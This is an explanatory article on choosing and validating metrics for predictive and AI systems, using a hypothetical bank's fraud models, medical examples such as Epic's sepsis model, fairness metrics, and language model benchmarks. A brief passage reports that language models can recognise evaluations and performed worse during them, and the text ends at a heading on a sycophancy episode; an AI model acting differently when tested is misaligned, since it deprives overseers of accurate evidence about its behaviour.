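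F1 is harder to defend than accuracy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 metrics on two criteria, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first criterion is that a metric should be proper, meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than one with the right probabilities. The second is that it should either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors.

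One reason is that F1 ignores the genuine payments that the bank allows. If the bank treated genuine payments as the class to detect, Model A's F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.999 even though its decisions stayed the same. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) also finds that rankings by F score don't match clinical usefulness in a cancer detection scenario.

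Van Calster and colleagues show the effect of improper metrics using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and data on 894 women. The model's estimates were too low on average. When the researchers corrected them, the metrics that reward accurate probabilities improved, but accuracy and F1 at the usual 10% threshold became markedly worse, so a team that selected models by F1 would have rejected the correction.

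### What AUC-ROC measures

An ROC curve plots recall against the share of genuine payments blocked, at every threshold. AUC-ROC, the area under this curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two frauds score 90% and 30%, and three genuine payments score 40%, 20% and 10%. The fraud scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC-ROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

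AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. If engineers divided every score by 100, AUC-ROC would still be 0.83, but no payment could reach a 4.8% threshold, so the software would block nothing.

An organisation needs a good ranking of cases when it can act on only a limited number of them, as when a hospital allocates intensive care beds. Suppose the bank could hold exactly 2,000 payments a month for checking. Every extra fraud among those 2,000 would mean one fewer wrongful block, so the model that caught more frauds would be better however harmful each type of error was. Flores and colleagues show that precision or recall among the selected cases is then a sufficient metric. They recommend AUC-ROC when the number of places varies.

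The bank's software has no such quota and can block any number of payments. AUC-ROC then depends on an odd assumption about costs, which nobody at the bank chose. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC-ROC reflects the average cost of errors across many values of *c*, which come from the model's own scores. Most payments at the bank would have scores close to zero, so AUC-ROC would mostly reflect situations in which a wrongful block hardly matters compared with a missed fraud.

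Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC-ROC). Some researchers reject the metric when one outcome is rare, as fraud is. Van Calster and colleagues reply that it measures how well a model separates two groups, and that nobody should expect it to reflect costs as well. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores for each group. They also accept that no value of AUC-ROC is high enough to prove a model useful.

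The two papers disagree less than their language suggests, since neither would support choosing between the bank's models on AUC-ROC alone. The bank's engineers could still use AUC-ROC to check whether Model A's scores contain enough information for a change of threshold to help.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a fraud counts as 1 and a genuine payment as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The table shows both scores for a single fraudulent payment.

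| Predicted chance of fraud | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

The last two predictions have almost the same Brier score, but the more confident mistake has twice the log loss.

Flores and colleagues favour the Brier score and log loss when nobody knows the exact costs of errors. Apart from a constant factor, the Brier score equals the average cost of a model's errors when every value of the relative cost *c* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Log loss is a similar average that gives more weight to extreme values of *c*, where one kind of error is far worse than the other. Both metrics measure calibration as well as ranking, whereas AUC-ROC measures only ranking.

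The weakness of averaging over every possible weighting of false positives against false negatives is that many of those weightings are absurd. Flores and colleagues reproduced a simulation by earlier critics of the Brier score, on which lower is better. A test that declared everyone healthy scored 0.20, and a highly sensitive test scored 0.41. At a 5% threshold, however, the sensitive test had a net benefit of 0.17 and the other test had none.

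Their solution is to average only over plausible costs. With thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and the useless one 0.35, which ranks them correctly. If the bank thinks a wrongful block costs between £20 and £60, its thresholds range from 4.8% to 13.0%. It would raise scores below 4.8% to 4.8%, lower scores above 13.0% to 13.0%, and calculate the Brier score. It would then subtract the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by the width of the range. A fraud with a score of 1% would count the same as one with a score of 0.01%, because the bank would allow both payments at any threshold it might use.

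Limiting the range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, which doctors could use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds for treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted for a 2% threshold, had the worst log loss over the full range (0.193, against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others) but the best between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123, against 0.0153). The comparison used only one dataset, and all four models ranked patients poorly, with AUC-ROC between 0.57 and 0.61.

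A bank that has settled on its costs doesn't need to average over thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) proves that at any single threshold, the model with the higher net benefit also has the lower corresponding Brier loss. The table adapts the recommendations of Flores and colleagues to the bank.

| Costs | The bank can block any number of payments | The bank can block only a limited number |
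|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm or net benefit | Precision or recall among the selected payments |
| Uncertain | Brier score or log loss over the plausible range | AUC-ROC, if the limit also varies |

None of these metrics measures whether acting on the predictions helps anyone. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a medical model can make patients worse off even if it has good discrimination or calibration after doctors start using it. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients may die, which would make the predictions look accurate.

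### Results for separate groups

A harm-based total can still hide who is harmed. Suppose new customers make 50,000 of the bank's monthly payments and receive 2,000 of Model B's wrongful blocks. The other 3,000 wrongful blocks fall on the remaining 950,000 payments. Model B wrongly blocks 4% of new customers' payments and 0.32% of everyone else's. The overall rate of 0.5% describes neither group well, and the expected harm would be £260,000 however the blocks were distributed.

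A disaggregated evaluation would reveal the difference. The groups don't have to be demographic. The bank already knows how long each customer has had an account, so it can compare newer and older customers without collecting sensitive data. It needs enough cases in each group, and 2,000 wrongful blocks are plenty.

The error metric should account for the harm from each error as well as the number of errors. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that judged its text prediction tool by how often people accepted the suggestions. After one member said that "usage is not a success metric", the team developed new metrics for the quality of suggestions and how catastrophic the failures were. At the bank, staff might take longer to release a new customer's payment because they have less history to check. If each wrongful block cost new customers £60 and everyone else £20, Model B's expected harm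 would rise by £80,000, to £340,000. Model A's expected harm would also rise, by an amount that depends on how many of its wrongful blocks fall on new customers. The bank could then use the 13.0% threshold for new customers and 4.8% for everyone else.

### Choosing among fairness metrics

Whether Model B treats new customers unfairly depends on the fairness metric. Suppose 640 of the 1,600 frauds it catches are on new customers' accounts. Its precision is then 24.2% both for new customers (640 ÷ 2,640) and for everyone else (960 ÷ 3,960). A block is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet new customers' payments are nearly 13 times as likely to be wrongly blocked. This can happen because fraud is much more common on new accounts.

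Improving the model usually won't resolve such conflicts, since mathematicians have shown that several common fairness metrics can almost never be achieved together. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) say that reporting them all doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide which results are acceptable. In *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, a position paper on recommender systems, Smith and Beattie (2022) warn that a team may feel rushed to "just choose one". They suggest starting from a written statement of the harm a system might cause.

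Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose choosing a metric in two steps. First, the team asks what purpose a concept such as fairness serves in this setting, and uses the answer to choose a conception, or explicit definition, of it. Then the team looks for a metric that captures what matters under that definition.

A bank deciding who gets a loan could compare approval rates between groups, as the impact ratio does, or compare how often members of each group receive loans they can't repay. One conception of fairness, from the philosopher John Rawls, holds that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. In simulations, equalising approval rates sometimes left disadvantaged groups worse off, because more of their members defaulted. Unaffordable loans did applicants the most harm, so under Rawls's conception the bank should first compare how often each group receives them. In medical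 diagnosis, the most harmful error may be a missed illness, and the same conception would then lead to comparing rates of missed illness instead.

Car insurance shows how a different conception of fairness leads to a different metric. If fairness means that people who face similar risks should share the costs of bad luck, then groups who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims. On this view, equal average premiums for men and women would be unfair if their risks differed, because the lower-risk group would subsidise the other.

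At least three conceptions of fairness could be applied to the payment system. To apply the Rawlsian one, suppose Model A catches 400 frauds on new customers' accounts and wrongly blocks 300 of their payments. Switching to Model B would save new customers 240 × £400, or £96,000, and cost them 1,700 × £20, or £34,000.

| Conception | Metric | Result for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A block should be equally good evidence of fraud for everyone | Precision in each group | Equal, at 24.2% |
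| Honest customers should face the same risk of a block | Share of payments wrongly blocked in each group | Unequal, at 4% and 0.32% |
| The worst-off group should be as well off as possible | Total harm to new customers | £62,000 a month better than Model A |

The bank still has to defend its choice of conception. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the loan example relies on Rawls's influence without arguing for his theory, and that competing conceptions can lead to different metrics. A team could also work backwards from a metric on which its model does well. The two steps would at least require the team to write down a reason that a customer or regulator could dispute.

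One concept may also need several metrics. A lottery for jobs, for example, would pass a test of equal treatment between groups even though it ignores merit. The bank might need one metric for who gets blocked and another for whether the appeals process treats customers properly.

### Harms that resist pricing

A late fee has a price. Losing a home or missing a funeral doesn't, and people may reasonably object to attaching one.

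Doctors often avoid the problem by comparing harms with each other instead of with money. For example, they can use the ADNEX model's estimate of the risk that a tumour is malignant to choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% risk threshold for extensive surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one at the lowest threshold and up to 1.5 at the highest. ADNEX had a higher net benefit across this range than operating extensively on everyone or on nobody, so the clinicians could agree that the model was useful without agreeing on how to weigh the harms.

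The bank could similarly ask customers how many wrongful blocks they would accept to prevent one theft. Model B is better if the answer is more than ten, and Model A is better if it is fewer. Answers may depend on whether people imagine being blocked or being robbed, so the bank should include customers who have experienced each.

The bank could also leave a harm out of the total and report it separately. Suppose wrongful blocks cause two lost tenancies a month under Model A and ten under Model B, and the £20 average doesn't include them. The bank would have to choose between Model A, with two lost tenancies and £340,000 of other harm, and Model B, with ten lost tenancies and £260,000 of other harm. Choosing Model B would mean accepting eight more lost tenancies to avoid £80,000 of other harm, or one for every £10,000. Managers who had refused to put a price on a tenancy would have to say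 whether they could defend that figure.

### Many small harms against a grave one

Once every harm has a monetary value, enough small harms can outweigh any grave one. If the bank values a lost tenancy at £10,000, 501 delays at £20 each outweigh it. Many people would deny that sparing hundreds of customers a brief delay could justify causing someone to lose their home. An average can also hide severe losses. A £20 average could mean that every blocked customer loses £20, or that one in 100 loses £2,000 and the rest lose nothing.

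Giving the grave harm more weight doesn't answer the objection, because it only increases the number of small harms needed to outweigh the grave one. Always giving the grave harm priority would be unworkable. Every payment the bank allows carries some risk of a devastating theft, so the bank would have to block all payments, and many tenants would then lose their homes.

A more practical answer is to set a separate limit for each grave harm and then, among the options that meet every limit, choose the one with the lowest total. If the bank allowed no more than five lost tenancies a month, Model B would fail because it results in ten, however low its total. The limit would still permit some lost tenancies, so the bank should set it with tenants and debt advisers and publish its reasons.

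Limits work less well when they apply to error rates. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, a study of children with suspected or confirmed infections, set its threshold so that the model identified at least 80% of high-risk patients. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such minimums seem reasonable but have no basis in decision theory, because they can require very different thresholds depending on how common the condition is and how many false alarms the model produces. If the bank required 80% recall, it would have to choose Model B even when a wrongful block cost £60. The 4,000 extra blocks would then cause £240,000 of harm to prevent 400 frauds, or £600 of harm for each £400 loss prevented.

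The bank may also be able to meet a limit without changing the model. If staff released blocked rent payments within an hour, Model B might cause far fewer lost tenancies even if it wrongly blocked just as many payments. Faster releases could also cut the average cost of a wrongful block from £60 to £20. Model B would then become the better choice, and the lowest achievable expected harm would fall from £380,000 to £260,000, although neither model's accuracy or F1 would change.

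## Checking that a test measures the harm

Model B had the lower expected harm, but that result depended on the hypothetical bank knowing which blocked payments were genuine. Suppose the bank doesn't investigate its blocks, and records a blocked payment as genuine only if the customer contests it. Of the 5,000 genuine payments that Model B blocks each month, customers contest 2,000 and give up on the other 3,000. The bank's records would show 2,000 wrong blocks and 4,600 frauds caught, with the 3,000 uncontested genuine payments counted as frauds. Model B's precision would appear to be 69.7% instead of 24.2%, and the model would seem to meet the 0.3% limit on wrong blocks, which it actually fails.

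The metric is sound, but the labels are wrong. A label is the recorded answer that a test compares with the system's output. The bank could check its labels by ringing a random sample of 200 customers who didn't contest a block. About 130 of the blocked payments should turn out to be genuine.

A good metric can also mislead if the test data differ from the cases the system will handle, or if testers see the product under conditions that customers never encounter.

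### Labels: cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Health systems treated that as a prediction of need.

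The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get such data. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race. The researchers compared each score with the patient's actual costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

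| Patients with the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing its predictions against actual cost would have revealed little wrong. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated their need relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and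 discrimination by doctors.

A simulation estimated the effect on admissions by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors, who could take other information into account, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in another simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

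The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
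| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a team could have defended any of these labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. That is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which removed the whole gap in health at the threshold.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis using its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

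The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, separately for each group. That measure, a count of chronic conditions, was also imperfect. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count may understate illness among people who see doctors less. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings, which don't depend on a diagnosis, showed the same pattern.

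### Data: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software serves more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed and validated the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

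Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on cases from outside the developer's own data. Epic had reported an AUC-ROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63 in 38,455 stays at their hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

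Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, leaving only 183 who had not received them.

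In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also pointed out that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Its point about the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, though a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the lower AUC-ROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

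The labels are part of the explanation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Timing was also a problem in the data. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that calculated the model's AUC-ROC for predictions from different stages of the hospital stay.

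| Predictions included | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last figure is barely better than guessing. The model seemed to pick up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. The bank would make the same mistake if its test data included a note that the customer had reported a fraud, because staff add that note after the money has gone. Testers can find this fault by running the model on recent local cases and removing anything not yet known at the moment of decision.

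Testing a model at one site isn't enough to show how well it works elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the original model with AUC-ROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. In the second row of the table, each version's threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

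| Result across the four systems | Original | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 also did well on predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an AUC-ROC of 0.80 to 0.90, which is an improvement on the weakness that earlier studies exposed. False alarms remain a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours of the alert. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another system's threshold could get very different results. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

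According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### Setting: buying the product like a customer

Consumer Reports buys the products it tests so that companies can't give it special treatment. Its shoppers negotiate for a car and pay the retail price, and the dealer usually finds out later who was buying. According to Hand, one dealer told Consumer Reports staff that he would have treated the customer differently if he had known where the car was going. The organisation spends more than $30 million a year on its purchases and refuses free samples and advertising.

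For financial apps, its testers open accounts, deposit money, move small amounts and read the app's messages when something goes wrong. The company doesn't know which accounts belong to them, an advantage most other evaluators lack. A bank validates its own model, a supplier vouches for its own controls, an auditor works within limits the firm sets, and a government examiner arrives by appointment. Hand argues that a product shown in a conference room, with a carefully chosen prompt, "is not the product that answers someone at eleven at night".

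In one of Hand's examples, a woman applies for a car loan in her bank's app. The app refuses her within seconds and cites her credit profile. It doesn't tell her which part of the profile was the problem, or that she can dispute an error. An accuracy test might count the refusal as correct, but a tester who imagined being in her position would notice that she doesn't know what to do next.

The hypothetical bank can test its own call centre this way. Suppose staff know that an inspector will ring on Tuesday, and they answer all 20 of her calls within five minutes. The bank then makes 20 unannounced calls at the same hour on another Tuesday, and staff answer only eight within five minutes. The inspector's result was accurate for that day, but it doesn't describe the service customers usually get.

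Concealing a test matters for some AI systems as well as for staff. Hand notes that language models can be good at recognising an evaluation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models performed worse during evaluations than elsewhere.

Anonymous testing also has limits. Testers can open only a limited number of accounts, so they can find a failure more easily than they can estimate how common it is. Their accounts are also new, and Model B wrongly blocks new customers' payments far more often than other people's, so testers would see many more wrong blocks than a typical customer does. A tester with a salary and savings also wouldn't lose her home because of a delay. The bank should combine anonymous tests with its records and interviews.

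### Construct validity in three steps

Checking a test's labels, data and setting helps to establish its construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what testers say it measures. The bank could check in three steps whether its test of release times measures harm from wrongly blocked payments, as intended.

The team first compares the test with the harm to see what the test leaves out, which psychologists call checking content validity. Release time measures how long a customer goes without her money, but not whether she needed it. A three-hour delay could ruin a journey, while a three-day delay might not matter for a transfer between savings accounts. The team could record urgent payments separately. It should also include customers who gave up and never got their payment released.

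The second step is to check whether the results agree with evidence the bank gathered in another way. If customers who waited longer also report worse consequences in interviews, that supports the test (convergent validity). The results also shouldn't track an unrelated quality more closely than they track harm (discriminant validity). For example, if staff spend longer checking large payments, release times might mostly reflect payment size rather than how much the delay mattered to the customer.

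*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a hiring tool, Retorio, that gave the same performance a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, or glasses to the applicant's face. Narayanan notes that companies selling such tools advertise their bias audits, but knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of validity. A tool that gave higher scores to everyone with a bookshelf in the background could still pass a bias audit if men and women were equally likely to have one there.

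Finally, the team checks whether the test predicts complaints or losses (predictive validity). Suppose the bank restores 900 customers' payments after an hour and another 100 after five days, and that nine of the first group (1%) and 15 of the second (15%) incur a late fee. Release time then predicts a loss to customers. Staff may have been slower to help customers who were already in difficulty, so the bank should compare people with similar finances before concluding that the delay caused the fees. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a component's measurement through to complaints or losses.

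A test can pass one step and fail another. If release times predict late fees but not complaints, for example, the complaints may be the weaker evidence of harm, because many people never complain.

### The validity of language model benchmarks

Researchers have recently begun applying these checks to language model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined the quality they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence of validity, and 16.0% with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

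Gaps in a test's coverage can be easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Benchmarks often disagree, especially on safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. They could all still be valid, because two benchmarks could use different but reasonable definitions of, say, bias. But rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark that developers often report, matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning,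 and report this as progress on bias.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, investigated where such disagreement comes from. They separated five benchmarks of harmful output into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer is the model, instructions and threshold that determine whether an answer counts as unsafe. They then ran every set of prompts with every scorer on 13 freely downloadable models. The table shows the results for one set of answers, all to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

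| Scorer | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | About 45% |
| HarmEval | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | About 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts only answers that give specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer generally altered a model's results more than changing the prompts did, though they call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models.

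The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks whichever combination the researchers used, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. The benchmarks also agreed more closely on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy or hate. A bank choosing a model for its chatbot could reasonably use such benchmarks to reject a very unsafe model, but not to choose between two mid-ranked models with slightly different scores.

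Evidence on the third step, prediction, is thinner. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented uses of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to deliver reliable benefits. One cause it identifies is "proxy displacement", or treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is. These cases can't establish how common the problem is, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use, across more than 300,000 interactions.

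### Goodhart's law

A test that passes all three steps can stop being valid once people have a reason to improve the result. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known form, that a measure people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* cites both and explains that this happens because people change their behaviour in response to the measure. Strathern's examples included universities, where researchers whose jobs depend on publications and citations have reason to pursue those instead of quality.

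Suppose the bank promises its fraud managers a bonus if recorded wrong blocks fall by half. They could improve the model, or they could move the instructions for contesting a block to a page that few customers find. If the number of customers who contest then falls from 2,000 to 1,000 a month, the managers earn their bonus even though Model B still blocks 5,000 genuine payments. The bonus has made the record an even worse measure of wrong blocks than it already was.

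*Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes this kind of exploitation, which the social scientist Donald Campbell described, from Goodhart's original concern that a relationship in past data may break down when the rules change. Such a breakdown can happen without bad faith. For example, the bank might notice that customers who receive a text message about a block get their money sooner, and set a target for sending texts. If those customers got their money sooner only because staff sent texts in the easiest cases, sending more texts would not get anyone their money sooner.

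Language model benchmarks can also degrade without cheating. When many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit it, an effect Bean and colleagues compare to leaking the questions. They cite evidence that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K scores had probably risen partly because models had seen the questions in training.

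*Putting Psychology to the Test* argues that benchmarks are useful until they become the main or only criterion, and recommends using several at once and revising them regularly. Using several helps only if people can't improve them all in the same way. At the bank, a second target for fewer complaints would also reward managers for hiding the instructions. Calling a random sample of customers who didn't contest a block would reveal this, as long as someone outside the fraud department makes the calls. Narayanan is similarly cautious about fairness metrics, arguing that they are at best diagnostics that can alert people to a problem and shouldn't be constraints a system has to satisfy.

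### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Every test of harm relies to some extent on a proxy, so a team that rejected all imperfect proxies would have no tests left. A proxy that gives the wrong level of harm can still show whether harm is rising or falling. Suppose Model A wrongly blocks 1,000 of the bank's customers a month, and one in five of them complains. The 200 complaints understate the number of wrong blocks by 80%, but if complaints rise to 300 after an update, the bank has good reason to suspect that wrong blocks have risen to about 1,500.

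That inference holds only if the share of customers who complain stays the same. If the bank had also added a complaint button to its app, the share might have risen from 20% to 30%, producing 300 complaints with no extra blocks. The change also has to be larger than chance would explain. A rise from 200 complaints to 210 could easily be random variation, but a rise to 300 almost certainly isn't.

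A proxy that tracks changes over time may still be unreliable for comparing groups. Healthcare costs might show that one hospital's patients needed more care this year than last, but health systems that used costs to compare the needs of Black and white patients got misleading results because the link between cost and need differed by race. The bank would have the same problem comparing complaints by age if older customers complained more readily than younger ones.

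An imperfect label can still be useful for comparing models. Wong and colleagues applied the same definition of sepsis to both versions of the Epic model, and version 2 did better at all four health systems. The definition misses patients whom doctors never tested and treated for infection, but it misses them for both versions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of version 2's improvement than of either version's true accuracy.

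Even this comparison could have been biased, because version 2 was sending alerts during the study while the original ran silently. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that count as signs of infection under the definition, which would make version 2 look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis had not become more common since the new alerts began, which makes a large bias unlikely.

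The bank can do a similar check by ringing 200 customers who didn't complain, before and after a major update. If the share who had a genuine payment blocked has changed, the relationship between complaints and wrong blocks no longer holds, and the bank needs to estimate it again before relying on the trend in complaints. It also shouldn't base managers' bonuses on the number of complaints.

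## Testing general-purpose models and revising tests after release

The hypothetical bank knows what its fraud model is for, so it can work out whom a wrong block might harm. Suppose it also builds a chatbot on another company's language model to explain blocks to customers. That company sells the same model to schools, law firms and software developers, and millions of people use it for whatever they like. The company can't list every situation in which the model might cause harm, so a method such as STPA, which depends on a known use, is of limited help.

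### Choosing tests without a fixed use

When choosing tests, a developer of a general-purpose model can start from what the model can do, broad categories of risk, or what people turn out to use it for.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches this threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also organises its Frontier Safety Framework around capability levels, and added a new kind of level in April 2026.

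This approach doesn't require the developer to predict who will use the model or why. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best available tools, to estimate how much help a determined attacker could get. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more capability out of the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. It starts from the four broad categories of risk in the EU's Code of Practice, which include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A category can include a risk that has no defined threshold yet, as with manipulation. Otherwise the two approaches overlap, because OpenAI mostly divides the categories into tiers of capability.

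Both documents concern very large harms. The *Preparedness Framework* covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. A chatbot that encouraged one bank customer to send her savings to a fraudster would fall far below either level.

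A developer that starts from observed use reads samples of conversations and complaints, then writes tests for what it finds. The bank might discover that customers ask its chatbot whether they can trust someone who has just phoned them, a use nobody had planned for.

| Starting point | Suits | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rare, severe harms that a developer must prevent before release | Harms from ordinary conversations, which need no special ability |
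| Risk category | Serious risks that nobody can yet tie to a threshold | Harms outside the categories; a category may also have no tests |
| Observed use | Common harms to the people who use the product | Harms that nobody notices or reports; the first victims of any harm |

Developers should test whether a model can help build a weapon before they release it. Other harms are so rare that a trial would probably miss them, yet they can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If an update harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people a week, but a trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. A developer therefore needs to test capabilities before release, sample use afterwards, and check against risk categories for anything both have missed.

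### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

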